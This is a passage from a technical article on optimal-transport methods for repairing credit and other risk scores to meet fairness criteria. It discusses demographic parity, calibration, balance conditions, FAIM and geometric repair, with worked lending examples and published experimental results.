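The second penalty is λ times the total variation distance, which is the share of each group that has no counterpart with the same score in the other group. Bringing two people closer together does nothing to reduce this penalty unless their scores become equal. The solution pairs members of A with members of B. If a pair has raw scores x and y, both people receive w_A x + w_B y when

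w_A w_B (x − y)² ≤ λ,

and otherwise both keep their raw scores. With λ = 10 in the running example, pairs up to 6.9 points apart merge.

Paired people need not have the same rank within their groups. Suppose two groups have three members each, with scores of 40, 50 and 60 in one and 50, 60 and 90 in the other. Partial repair would change all six scores. With a total variation penalty of λ = 100, the best plan pairs 50 with 50 and 60 with 60. The remaining scores, 40 and 90, are too far apart to merge, so nobody's score changes.

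Generali Lince and colleagues call the W2 penalty egalitarian, because everyone shares in closing the gap. They call the total variation penalty sufficientarian, because it achieves equality for as many people as possible without moving scores far and leaves the full disparity in place for the rest. In the running example, the rest would mostly be B's lowest scorers. About 37% of B but only 2% of A score below 40, so few of these people have a counterpart in A with a similar score. A lender who wants to help them should avoid this penalty or make it large.

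Their main advance concerns models that don't know a person's group when they make a prediction. A common shortcut is to guess the group from the other features and then apply that group's map, but wrong guesses leave a gap between the groups. Generali Lince and colleagues instead describe each person by two numbers, the raw score h and

d = P(A | features)/w_A − P(B | features)/w_B.

This second number is positive if the person's features are more common in A, negative if they are more common in B, and zero if they reveal nothing. An optimal plan pairs people with positive and negative d. Under the W2 penalty, a pair with numbers (h₁, d₁) and (h₂, d₂) keeps a gap of

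(h₁ − h₂)/(1 + λ(|d₁| + |d₂|)),

and each person moves by λ|d| times that remaining gap. The change therefore falls mainly on people whose features clearly indicate a group, whether or not they belong to it. Someone with d = 0 keeps the raw score.

They tested the method on the law school data, this time predicting first-year grades, and on data about crime in US communities. It matched or outperformed two existing methods for models that don't use group membership as an input, and ran up to 28 times faster than one of them. The W2 penalty gave a better trade-off than the total variation penalty even when they measured unfairness by total variation. This could not happen with exact distributions, because each penalty is optimal for its own measure. It probably happened here because the final step fits a regression to the repaired scores so that the method can handle new people. A regression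 can fit the gradual shifts of partial repair more easily than the abrupt merging of pairs.

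## What repair costs in accuracy and calibration

In the running example, the mean squared change in scores is U = 52.5 squared points under full repair and θ²U under partial repair. These figures measure lost accuracy only under certain conditions.

### When U is the lost accuracy

For a raw score f, a repaired score g and an outcome Y,

E(Y − g)² = E(Y − f)² + E(f − g)² + 2E[(Y − f)(f − g)].

If the last term is zero, repair raises the mean squared error by exactly U. Chzhen and colleagues made that term zero by assuming that f is the expected outcome given a person's features and group. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* points out that, for squared error, this expectation is all that matters about the outcome.

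If a repair uses only the raw score and the group, the last term is also zero under a weaker condition. The condition is that, within each group, the average outcome among people with a given raw score equals that score. A lender can check this from past outcomes. But then U is only the accuracy lost by repairing this particular model, and a better model might lead to a more accurate fair score.

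Suppose the raw scores in the running example are percentage chances of repayment and are correct in both groups, with repayment counted as 100 and default as 0. Repair then raises the mean squared error by 2.3%, from 2,285 to about 2,338. This percentage understates the loss of accuracy because most of the error is chance that no score could predict. Giving everyone the average score of 55.5 has an error of 2,470. The raw scores improve on that by 185, and the repair loses 28% of the improvement.

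For normally distributed scores, *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) splits U into the variance of the groups' averages and the variance of their standard deviations. The second part is 5.25 here, so full parity would still cause a loss of that size if both groups already averaged 55.5.

Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, consider the loss of accuracy from enforcing full parity unnecessary when the concern is a gap in average credit scores or salaries. They train a model with a penalty on the variance of its average prediction across groups, or across values of a continuous attribute. On a benchmark of 21 data sets and on US community crime data, their method matched or beat existing ones in balancing accuracy against differences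 in averages. A lender who may change thresholds still needs full parity.

### Poor scores and biased records

If the raw scores are wrong, repair can make them more accurate. Suppose A's scores are correct but everyone in B is scored 10 points too low, so that B's scores average 45 while its true chances of repayment average 55. Repair raises B's scores by 10.5 points on average, which removes most of the error, but it also lowers A's correct scores.

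| Scores | Squared error above that of the best prediction |
|---|---|
| Raw | 30 |
| Raw, then repaired | 19.5 |
| Corrected | 0 |
| Corrected, then repaired | 10.5 |

Repair lowers the error here whenever the model's scores for B are more than about 8.3 points too low. But a lender who finds that repair improves accuracy should correct the model first, because repairing the corrected scores gives a smaller error. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) prescribes the same order, first estimating the expected outcome and then moving the groups to the barycenter.

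The same arithmetic applies when the records are biased, but the correction is no longer available. Suppose an employer's scores predict performance ratings perfectly on average, and supervisors rate everyone in B 10 points too low. Repair adds 52.5 to the squared error measured against the ratings, but it reduces the squared error measured against true performance from 30 to 19.5. The employer can't tell from the ratings which figure is relevant, so it needs other evidence about how biased they are.

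In Shilova and colleagues' experiment on photographs, accuracy fell by about one percentage point after repair. This is weak evidence of harm, because accuracy was measured against biased labels. The model had also amplified the labels' bias against people with the darkest skin, so some of the repair may have corrected errors the model had added.

### Yes-or-no decisions

If the threshold is drawn at random, W1 equals the expected share of decisions that repair changes. Jiang and colleagues proved that the W1 barycenter, with groups weighted by size, minimises this share. *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport* (Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses W1 for classification and W2 for regression.

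In the running example, the W1 barycenter is A's distribution. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 100, moving B onto it changes 4.5% of decisions, compared with 6.3% for the W2 barycenter, though changing fewer decisions does not always mean fewer mistakes.

In *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023) studied classifiers that accept every group at the same rate. They proved that the most accurate of these classifiers accepts everyone whose W2-repaired score is at least 1/2, provided that the raw scores are the true probabilities and have a continuous distribution on an interval in each group.

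A short calculation shows why. Accepting someone with a probability p of repaying, instead of rejecting them, lowers the expected number of errors by 2p − 1. With equal acceptance rates, the lender accepts everyone above the same rank u in each group. At that rank, the average benefit of accepting one more person is

Σ_s w_s (2Q_s(u) − 1) = 2Q̄(u) − 1,

where Q_s is group s's quantile function and Q̄ is the barycenter's. The benefit reaches zero when Q̄(u) = 1/2, so the lender should stop at a repaired score of 1/2.

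The table applies a threshold of 50 in the running example, again treating raw scores as correct percentage chances of repayment.

| Scores | A accepted | B accepted | Decisions changed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 84.1% | 36.9% | 0% | 38.0% |
| W1 barycenter | 84.1% | 84.1% | 14.2% | 40.7% |
| W2 barycenter | 68.4% | 68.4% | 20.5% | 39.8% |

Using the W2 barycenter as the target changes more decisions than using the W1 barycenter, but leads to fewer errors. With the W1 barycenter, the lender accepts people in B whose chance of repaying is as low as 30%. With the W2 barycenter, the lowest chance among those accepted is about 38% in B and 55% in A.

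Gaucher and colleagues also proved that parity raises the lowest possible error rate by at most √U. Here that bound is 7.2 percentage points, and the actual rise is less than two.

Their theorem also covers other performance measures, including balanced accuracy and the F-score. The F-score is twice the number of correct acceptances, divided by the number of people who would repay plus the number accepted. For each measure, the best fair classifier still applies one threshold to the W2-repaired scores, and only the threshold changes. For the F-score, the best threshold θ* solves

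θ* P(Y = 1) = E[max(g − θ*, 0)],

where g is the repaired score as a probability. This is the usual equation for the best threshold without a fairness requirement, with g in place of the raw score. In the running example, θ* is about 0.36. Parity at every threshold therefore costs no more accuracy than parity at the one threshold the lender uses.

### Other ways to measure error

The W2 barycenter is not the best target for every kind of prediction error. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, give a general rule. Let C(x, q) be the expected loss from predicting q for someone whose best unrestricted prediction is x. At each rank u, the best common score is the q that minimises

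Σ_s w_s C(Q_s(u), q).

The rule requires the outcome to depend on a person's features and group only through x. It also requires a loss that is minimised by matching equal ranks, as most common losses are.

The answer is the weighted average Q̄(u) for both squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a model to predict probabilities. For Poisson-distributed counts, the rule averages the groups' expected counts, even if the model predicts their logarithms.

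Absolute error has no such simple formula. The best common score is the median outcome among everyone at rank u, with the groups weighted by size. At the middle rank of the running example, the raw scores are 60 in A and 45 in B. If outcomes are normally distributed around the raw scores with a standard deviation of 5, the best common score is 57.2. If the standard deviation is 20, it is 55.6, almost the weighted average. If outcomes always equal the raw scores, it is 60, and B has no influence.

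Their method trains a model for each group and ranks people within their groups by its predictions. It then fits one nondecreasing function from ranks to actual outcomes, using the chosen loss, and this function gives the repaired scores. The fit needs no fairness constraint because any function of within-group rank satisfies parity. Unlike ordinary repair, this step requires outcomes, but it also corrects errors in the level of the scores. With squared error, it would therefore reach the 10.5 in the earlier table directly from the uncorrected scores.

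Feng and colleagues tested the method on the crime data by predicting quantiles of the crime rate, using four racial groups and 100 random splits. It had a lower prediction loss than an earlier method that looks for the fair score closest to the original quantile estimate, and it kept the parity gap small. Both methods use each community's group. In a second test, they predicted how many daily activities 12,766 older Americans needed help with, grouping people by whether they were married. The method again greatly reduced the gap, with a modest loss of accuracy. In both tests, they computed ranks and fitted the common function on the models' training data, although their theory requires separate samples.

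### What the experiments found

Chzhen and colleagues' 2020 experiments, still a common reference point, used five data sets, three kinds of model and 30 random splits, with 30% of the data held out for testing. The table shows their results for random forests. Each cell gives the mean squared error, then the largest gap in acceptance rates at any threshold. The middle column is for a method by Agarwal and colleagues that builds the fairness requirement into training.

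| Prediction | Plain forest | Agarwal and colleagues | Barycenter repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates, 1,994 communities | 0.020, 0.45 | 0.029, 0.13 | 0.033, 0.08 |
| Grades, 20,649 law students | 0.046, 0.11 | 0.050, 0.04 | 0.064, 0.02 |
| Grades, US youth survey | 0.055, 0.55 | 0.065, 0.07 | 0.070, 0.03 |
| Grades, 649 Portuguese students | 3.59, 0.45 | 3.87, 0.07 | 4.18, 0.02 |
| Grades, 5,000 university students | 1.31, 0.10 | 1.40, 0.02 | 1.49, 0.01 |

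Barycenter repair had the smallest gap in all 15 combinations of data and model, and the largest error in 14. Chzhen and colleagues stress that the percentage increase in error was smaller than the percentage reduction in the gap. But the two percentages measure different things, and the results do not show which method is most accurate at the same gap, a comparison that partial repair would have allowed.

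On the crime data, repair increased the forest's error by 0.013, which is close to what the theory predicts. The two groups of communities are nearly equal in size and have average crime rates of 0.35 and 0.13. If the model reproduces these averages, U is at least 0.25 × 0.22², or about 0.012.

The law school result is harder to explain. Repair raised the error by 0.018, although the initial gap was only 0.11. If both groups' scores were normal with equal spread, their averages would be about 0.28 standard deviations apart, and U would be at most 2% of the variance within a group. For grades on a scale from 0 to 1, that is less than 0.005, so much of the increase probably had some other cause.

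In 2025, Tierny and colleagues repeated the test with linear models on the crime and law school data. They also added records of more than 130,000 intensive care patients, for whom they predicted a blood pressure reading. Each cell shows the root mean squared error, then the largest gap, averaged over 50 runs.

| Data | Original model | Group left out | Barycenter repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.15, 0.61 | 0.15, 0.55 | 0.19, 0.12 |
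| Law school | 0.37, 0.43 | 0.37, 0.13 | 0.37, 0.07 |
| Intensive care | 10.3, 0.15 | 10.3, 0.14 | 10.4, 0.03 |

On the crime data, the squared error rose by about 0.014, again close to the predicted U. On the law school data, the loss didn't show at two decimal places. The model explained only 15% of the variation in grades within groups, so its scores contained little information to lose. Most of the gap there came from the model's direct use of race, since leaving race out reduced it from 0.43 to 0.13.

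### Whether the methods had the same information

Barycenter repair uses each person's group at prediction time. Gaucher and colleagues list two of the 2020 baselines, including the method by Agarwal and colleagues, among work on models that can't use the group. Barycenter repair therefore had an advantage in the 2020 comparison, which partly measures the value of knowing the group. Petrulionyte and colleagues' comparison is more even, because every method predicts from the same features without the protected attribute.

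Jiang and colleagues trained the same W1-penalised logistic regression with and without the group as an input. They also tested repairing a model's scores after training, which requires knowing the group. The table shows error rates at a threshold of 0.5.

| Data | Original model | Penalty, group known | Penalty, group hidden | Repair of finished scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census income | 14.2% | 19.9% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
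| German credit | 24.8% | 30.6% | 30.6% | 25.8% |
| Bank marketing | 9.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 10.0% |
| Crime | 11.6% | 31.3% | 31.3% | 32.1% |

Hiding the group raised the error only on the census data. On the crime data, the task was to identify the 30% of communities with the highest crime rates, so predicting "not high" for every community would be wrong about 30% of the time. None of the three fair versions did better. With eight racial groups and only 1,495 communities for training, the groups may have been too small.

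Jiang and colleagues preferred to average the error rate over all thresholds. By that measure, some of the fair models had a lower error than the original one. On the German data, the penalty with the group hidden reduced the average from 31.9% to 30.9%. This does not show that fairness improved the predictions, because a model can also lower this average by making its probabilities too extreme. Averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1, the error rate equals the average absolute difference between the score and the outcome. If everyone has a 70% chance of repaying, a score of 0.7 has an average error of 0.42, but a score of 1 has an average error of 0.30.

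### Order and spacing within a group

Repair keeps the order of people within each group but changes the gaps between their scores. In the running example, a gap of 10 points becomes 11.5 points in A and 7.7 in B. For a linear model with normally distributed features, Tierny and colleagues show that this rescaling is the same as multiplying every feature's coefficient by one factor per group. If a year of work experience adds two points to a raw score, it adds 2.3 points after repair in A and about 1.5 in B.

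With other distributions, the factor varies along the scale. The map T_s has the slope

T_s′(x) = p_s(x) / p̄(T_s(x)),

where p_s is the density of the group's raw scores and p̄ that of the barycenter. Repair therefore pulls people apart where their group is more crowded than the target, and pushes them together where it is sparser.

Suppose almost everyone belongs to a group with scores spread evenly from 40 to 70. In a very small second group, half the members score between 40 and 45 and the other half between 65 and 70. Repair spreads this small group almost evenly over the whole range. It moves members with raw scores of 44 and 45 three points apart, and gives members with raw scores of 45 and 65 nearly the same score, about 55. If the raw scores were accurate, repair has erased a real difference of 20 points. This doesn't affect acceptance decisions based on rank within the group, but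 it would change a loan size or salary based on the score.

### How repair breaks calibration

A score is calibrated if it corresponds to the same outcome rate in every group. Suppose again that the raw scores in the running example are correct percentage chances of repayment. A repaired score of 55.5 comes from a raw score of 60 in A and 45 in B, so 60% of people with that repaired score in A repay, compared with 45% in B.

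| Repaired score | Repayment rate in A | Repayment rate in B | Rate for both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 46.5% | 24.8% | 40% |
| 55.5 | 60.0% | 45.0% | 55.5% |
| 70 | 72.6% | 63.9% | 70% |
| 85 | 85.7% | 83.5% | 85% |

In the last column, the repaired score is still correct for the population as a whole, because 70% of the people at every repaired score belong to A and the barycenter averages the groups' raw scores with the same weights. A calibration check that pools the groups would therefore miss the problem.

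No other repair could avoid it. If a score is calibrated in each group, its average in a group equals that group's repayment rate. Parity gives every group the same average score, so both conditions can hold only if the groups repay at the same rate. (Calibration also conflicts with equal error rates, which is a separate problem.)

A lender who only accepts or rejects applicants can still use the repaired score, but accepted applicants would repay at different rates in the two groups. With a threshold of 60, 71% of those accepted in group A would repay, compared with 61% in group B.

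The consequences are greater for a lender who prices by score. Suppose the lender charges an upfront fee equal to the expected loss on a loan of $1,000, and recovers nothing after a default. At a repaired score of 55.5, the fee is $445. The true expected loss is $400 for a borrower in A and $550 for one in B, so the lender gains $45 on each loan to A and loses $105 on each loan to B. With 70% of borrowers in A, the gains and losses cancel out.

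That balance depends on who accepts the offer. A competitor who prices by raw score could offer borrowers in A a fee of $400. If enough of them left to make the groups equal in size, the original lender would lose $30 per loan on average. Refitting the maps with the new shares would raise the fee to $475 and restore the balance, but it would also give the remaining borrowers in A another reason to leave. The lender must therefore track the mix of borrowers at each score, not just the mix of applicants.

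The lender also has to keep the raw scores, or convert repaired scores back with each group's map, to forecast losses and set reserves. Using the converted scores to set fees would undo the repair, because borrowers in B would again pay more than borrowers in A with the same repaired score.

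## Repair that takes the true outcome into account

Demographic parity does not take into account people's actual outcomes. Suppose again that the raw scores in the running example are correct percentage chances of repayment. Then 60% of group A and 45% of group B would repay, but full repair gives both groups the same distribution of scores. A common objection is that this erases a real difference. The alternative is to match scores among people with the same outcome, so that those who would repay in A have scores like those who would repay in B.

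Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, define two conditions of this kind. A score has balance for the positive class if people who turn out positive, here those who repay, have the same average score in every group. Balance for the negative class is the same condition for those who do not repay. The two conditions extend equal error rates from yes-or-no decisions to scores.

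| Average score | Repayers in A | Repayers in B | Defaulters in A | Defaulters in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 61.7 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 40.9 |
| Fully repaired | 57.4 | 59.3 | 52.6 | 52.4 |

The raw scores fail both conditions. Full repair almost balances the negative class in this example, but it overshoots for the positive class. Some imbalance was inevitable because both groups average 55.5 after repair and B has fewer repayers. If repayers and defaulters each had the same average in both groups, B's overall average would be lower. The only exception is a score that is no higher on average for repayers than for defaulters, which is useless to a lender. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for yes-or-no decisions: acceptance rates and error rates can both be equal only if the groups have equal base rates (shares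 of positive people) or the classifier decides at random.

### Why calibration conflicts with balance

The conflict with calibration drew wide attention through COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend had higher scores than white defendants who did not. Defenders of the score replied that it was about equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no score can be calibrated and satisfy both kinds of balance unless the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

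The proof is short. Put scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and let p be the share of a group who repay, x the average score of its defaulters and y that of its repayers. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, or (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

With both kinds of balance, x and y are the same in every group. If y is less than 1, dividing gives

p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y).

The right-hand side is the same for every group, so p must be too. If y is 1, then x is 0 and the score is perfect. In the running example, p/(1 − p) is 1.5 in A and 0.82 in B, so no score a lender could realistically build would meet all three conditions. Zehlike and colleagues note that the proof needs only the group averages to be right, a much weaker requirement than calibration at every score. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that meeting the conditions approximately requires roughly equal base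 rates or nearly perfect prediction.

Calibration can, however, coexist with one kind of balance. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) start from calibrated scores and make them less informative for the group with the smaller errors, by giving randomly chosen members the group's average score in place of their own. The scores stay calibrated, but the average scores of the group's repayers and defaulters move closer together.

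This fails in the running example. Repayers' scores average 61.7 in A and 50 in B, and even giving everyone in A the group average would only lower A's figure to 60. The lender would first need a better model for B. If that model raised the average for B's repayers to 61, the lender would still have to replace the scores of 40% of A, chosen at random, with the group average. Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to this randomness, and suggest it may be better to choose one goal.

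A lender who uses only one threshold is less constrained. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) gives the condition under which a set of decisions could come from calibrated scores and a single threshold. In each group, the share of accepted people who repay must be at least the threshold, and the share of rejected people who would default must exceed one minus the threshold. The paper uses this condition to find when equal error rates are also possible.

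Suppose a good model lets the lender accept 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. Of those accepted, 86% repay in A and 77% in B. Of those rejected, 27% would have repaid in A and 17% in B. If the lender uses these four percentages as scores, the scores are calibrated and a threshold of 50 gives both groups equal error rates. But a threshold of 80 would reject everyone in B while still accepting some applicants in A, so error rates that are equal at one threshold can differ at another.

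### How FAIM mixes the three conditions

Zehlike and colleagues wanted a tool for balancing conflicting legal duties. Their FAir Interpolation Method (FAIM), published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2025, lets the user choose a compromise. It requires past scores with known outcomes and works in five steps.

1. Recalibrate the scores. In each group, replace each raw score with the share of people with that score who turned out positive.
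2. Take the raw scores of each group's true negatives, the people who turned out negative whatever their score. Compute the barycenter of these distributions, with groups weighted by size, and move the true negatives onto it.
3. Do the same for the true positives.
4. Within each group, take a weighted barycenter of the three resulting distributions. The weights add up to 1 and set the importance of each condition. (The paper calls them θ, but they are different from the repair level.)
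5. Map the group's raw scores to this last barycenter by matching ranks.

FAIM can score new people because the map in step 5 uses only a person's raw score and group. Outcomes are needed only for fitting. In the PyPI package, `fit` takes scores, outcomes and groups, while `predict` takes only scores and groups.

That last step also weakens the result. Zehlike and colleagues state that a condition given all the weight is met exactly. This is true for calibration if higher raw scores go with higher repayment rates, because step 5 then reproduces the recalibration. It is generally false for balance, because step 2 moves only the defaulters, while step 5 moves everyone with the same raw score together, whether they defaulted or repaid. In the running example, step 2 gives defaulters in both groups an average of 52.5. After step 5 they average about 55 in A and 48 in B, a gap of 7 points compared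 with 16.6 in the raw scores.

The paper is also inconsistent about what step 2 passes to step 4. In the formula, it is the common distribution of the true negatives, and putting full weight on that distribution would produce demographic parity. In a pseudocode comment, it is the distribution of the whole group after only the true negatives have moved. The calculation above follows the comment, which fits the published results better.

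Li and colleagues suggest another way to handle unknown outcomes in their repair for scores with several components. They fit a separate map for each combination of group and outcome, then choose a new person's map using the outcome the model predicts. If the prediction is wrong, the person's score is repaired with the wrong map. Two people just either side of the model's cut-off can also receive quite different repaired scores.

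### Three experiments with FAIM

Zehlike and colleagues first tested FAIM on 100,000 synthetic loan applicants in two groups of about equal size. Each applicant has a true score, which determines whether they are creditworthy, and a predicted score, which determines whether they get a loan. The cut-off for both scores is zero. True scores average 1 in the advantaged group and −1 in the other, while predicted scores average 2 and −3, so the model exaggerates a real difference between the groups.

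| Weights in FAIM | Accuracy | Uncreditworthy people accepted, advantaged group | Uncreditworthy people accepted, disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before FAIM | 0.852 | 86.9% | 0.0% |
| All on calibration | 0.885 | 56.0% | 3.2% |
| All on the negative class | 0.879 | 39.2% | 1.6% |
| All on the positive class | 0.865 | 91.8% | 7.4% |
| Equal | 0.883 | 56.0% | 5.7% |

(The paper's text gives the first rate in the advantaged group as 47.7%, but that is the size of its fall from 86.9% to 39.2%.)

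With equal weights, accuracy rose from 0.852 to 0.883, and the share of creditworthy people rejected in the disadvantaged group fell from 99.0% to 45.0%. But recalibration alone was slightly more accurate, so the gain seems to come from correcting a model that was wrong by design. Even with all the weight on the negative class, the groups' false-positive rates still differed widely, at 39.2% and 1.6%.

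The second experiment used COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, which run from 1 to 10. Zehlike and colleagues counted a score of 5 or more as high risk. In their detailed results, which are for men and women, FAIM changed the classification only of people who scored 5. Before FAIM, all of these people counted as high risk, although only 49.5% of the men and 38.7% of the women reoffended. Giving calibration full weight moved the women to low risk and raised accuracy among people with this score from 0.470 to 0.521. The other three settings moved both sexes to low risk, which raised accuracy to 0.530. These three settings have the same effect as raising the cut-off from 5 to 6 for everyone, which needs no optimal transport. Zehlike and colleagues recommend abandoning the COMPAS model because its accuracy is so poor, and they present the experiment only as a technical comparison with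 earlier work.

For the third experiment they collected data on 81,048 articles of women's clothing from Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. They kept the 62,461 articles from brands with high or low visibility, which they measured by how often customers saw a brand's articles. An article counted as relevant if enough of the people who saw it clicked on it.

| Weights in FAIM | Relevant articles found, high visibility | Relevant articles found, low visibility | Irrelevant articles selected, high visibility | Irrelevant articles selected, low visibility |
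|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before FAIM | 23.8% | 1.2% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| All on calibration | 60.4% | 18.6% | 36.1% | 5.5% |
| All on the negative class | 18.9% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| All on the positive class | 19.6% | 10.4% | 9.9% | 2.7% |
| Equal | 29.4% | 12.4% | 15.3% | 3.3% |

Recalibration helped low-visibility brands most in absolute terms, but it widened the gap in the share of relevant articles found from 23 to 42 percentage points. Either balance condition reduced that gap to about 9 points. The two conditions had nearly the same effect, so on these data the weight given to calibration mattered more than which condition was used.

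### Choosing the repair level to equalise error rates

FAIM uses the outcomes to build new target distributions. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, by Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues, proposes geometric repair, which is partial repair toward the ordinary barycenter. It uses the outcomes only to choose the repair level θ.

The aim is distributional parity, which is defined for a chosen rate, such as the true-positive rate (the share of repayers accepted). It holds when the absolute gap between the groups' rates, averaged over all thresholds, is zero, so that the rates agree at every threshold. If the chosen rate is the acceptance rate, distributional parity is the same as demographic parity.

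They proved that the average gap is a convex function of θ, so a simple search can find the best value. The reason is easiest to see for the true-positive rate. As with acceptance rates, the average gap over thresholds is a W1 distance. Here it equals the average score difference between repayers at the same rank in A and B. Each repayer's score changes linearly with θ, so the difference at a given rank is the absolute value of a linear function of θ. Such a function is convex, and an average of convex functions is also convex.

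In the running example, full repair overshoots for repayers, and a θ of 0.86 gives repayers an average score of 58.0 in both groups. Their standard deviations are then 11.1 in A and 11.3 in B, so true-positive rates are almost equal at every threshold. Defaulters' average scores still differ by about 2.5 points between the groups. One value of θ can't always satisfy both conditions, although here it comes fairly close.

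Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested the method on US census data by predicting whether people earned more than $50,000. The table shows results for a logistic regression when groups were defined by race and the aim was to equalise true-positive rates. AUC, the last column, is the probability that a randomly chosen high earner scores above a randomly chosen low earner.

| Scores | Average gap over thresholds | Largest gap at any threshold | AUC |
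|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.219 | 0.430 | 0.834 |
| Geometric repair | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.816 |
| Jiang and colleagues' full repair | 0.028 | 0.129 | 0.800 |

The best θ was about 0.73. It gave nearly the same average gap as full repair, and its main benefits were a smaller maximum gap and a slightly higher AUC. When the aim combined true- and false-positive rates, the best θ was about 0.75, and the average gap fell from 0.142 to 0.021.

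The results were weaker for men and women, with a different type of model. The average gap in true-positive rates fell from 0.065 to 0.014, but the combined measure fell only from 0.035 to 0.032, and the largest gap on that measure didn't improve. Geometric repair can only move scores along the path to the barycenter, and here no point on that path was much better than the starting point.

### Comparing people of equal ability

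Outcomes may themselves reflect unfair treatment. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, therefore compare people with the same underlying ability. They use a causal model in which a student's gender or race and ability both affect coursework, and coursework affects later grades. A prediction is counterfactually fair if its distribution would be the same had the student belonged to another group, with ability unchanged. In their model this is equivalent to demographic parity among students of equal ability v. The most accurate fair score is then the barycenter repair within each level of ability,

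g(x, s) = Σ_t w_t Q_t|v(F_s|v(f(x, s))),

where F_s|v and Q_s|v describe the raw scores of members of group s with ability v.

Ability is continuous, so in practice they divide it into intervals and repair the scores within each one. The width of the intervals is a compromise, as it was for skin tone. With the best number of intervals, which grows roughly as the cube root of the sample size n, the bound on the remaining unfairness shrinks like n^(−1/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes about eight times as many people. They also proved that, in the worst case, no method can estimate the best fair score at a faster rate in squared error. The repair needs group membership and an estimate of ability, but no outcomes.

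This method's causal model assumes that ability has the same distribution in every group, so it does not address the objection that the groups really differ. Under that assumption, parity at each level of ability implies parity overall, which makes the method a stricter form of demographic parity. It suits someone who believes that the differences between groups come from bias.

The stricter form helps in an artificial example where the predicted grade rises with ability in one group and falls with ability in the other. Ordinary repair matches students whose predicted grades have the same rank within their groups, so it pairs the most able students in one group with the least able in the other. This gave the two groups the same overall distribution of predicted grades, but a quarter of the original unfairness between students of equal ability remained. The new method removed all of this unfairness,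 though its prediction error was 18% larger than that of ordinary repair.

They also predicted first-year grades for black and white law students, with two estimates of ability. In the table, 1 is the original model's result, and unfairness is a squared W2 distance.

| Estimate of ability | Repair | Prediction error | Unfairness at equal ability | Overall unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Ordinary | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.005 |
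| Causal model | Within ability levels | 1.054 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Neural network | Ordinary | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.007 |
| Neural network | Within ability levels | 1.002 | 0.2 | 0.769 |

Generali Lince and colleagues removed nearly all the overall unfairness when they used the causal model's estimate of ability, but 77% of it remained when they used the neural network's. The neural network's estimates must have differed between black and white students, contrary to the method's assumption, because otherwise parity at equal ability would have produced overall parity. The researchers acknowledge that bias may persist if the ability estimate is poor or remains linked to the protected characteristic. A user can't tell from the scores alone which estimate to trust.

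### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

Balance for the positive class only helps people who are recorded as positive. In criminal justice, for example, the recorded outcome is usually rearrest, which also depends on where police patrol. A repair that treats such records as the truth carries their bias into the repaired scores.

In the experiments of *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), relabelling some of a disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative before training harmed fairness more than reducing the group's share of the data. The relabelling particularly affected the group's true-positive rate, and even relabelling one case in five could have a sizeable effect.

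A fairness check that uses the same biased records may miss the bias. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studied models that outline objects in images, and deliberately corrupted one group's training labels. On photographs of faces, raising corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the accuracy gap measured against the corrupted labels from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the gap measured against clean labels grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. Closing the first gap could therefore widen the real one. The task is far from credit scoring, but a lender with biased records faces the same difficulty and has no clean labels to check against.

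Lenders have a further problem: they only learn whether the people they accept repay. If a lender fills in the missing outcomes with predictions, then, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows, the measured true-positive rate equals the real one multiplied by

κ = (real number of positives) / (number of positives in the completed records).

Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in A and 45 of 100 in B would repay, and the lender accepts two-thirds of these repayers in each group, 40 in A and 30 in B. The completed records show the correct 60 repayers in A but only 36 in B, because the predictions underestimate how many of B's rejected applicants would have repaid. The measured true-positive rates are therefore 67% in A and 83% in B. A repair that equalised these rates would lower B's scores or raise A's, although the lender was already accepting repayers at the same rate in both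 groups.

Zehlike and colleagues advise using FAIM only where outcomes are reliable enough and mean the same thing in each group. Otherwise they prefer methods that don't depend on outcomes, such as demographic parity. A lender can also improve its records by approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject and seeing whether they repay, but it then bears the extra defaults. Zehlike and colleagues considered a similar experiment for Zalando, showing less visible articles more often to learn which ones customers want, but judged it too expensive.

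## Treating equal raw scores differently, and what the law says

The main objection to score repair is that it can treat two people differently when they differ only in their group. In the running example, a raw score of 60 becomes 55.5 in group A and 67 in group B, so a lender who accepts repaired scores of 60 or more rejects the applicant from group A and accepts the one from group B.

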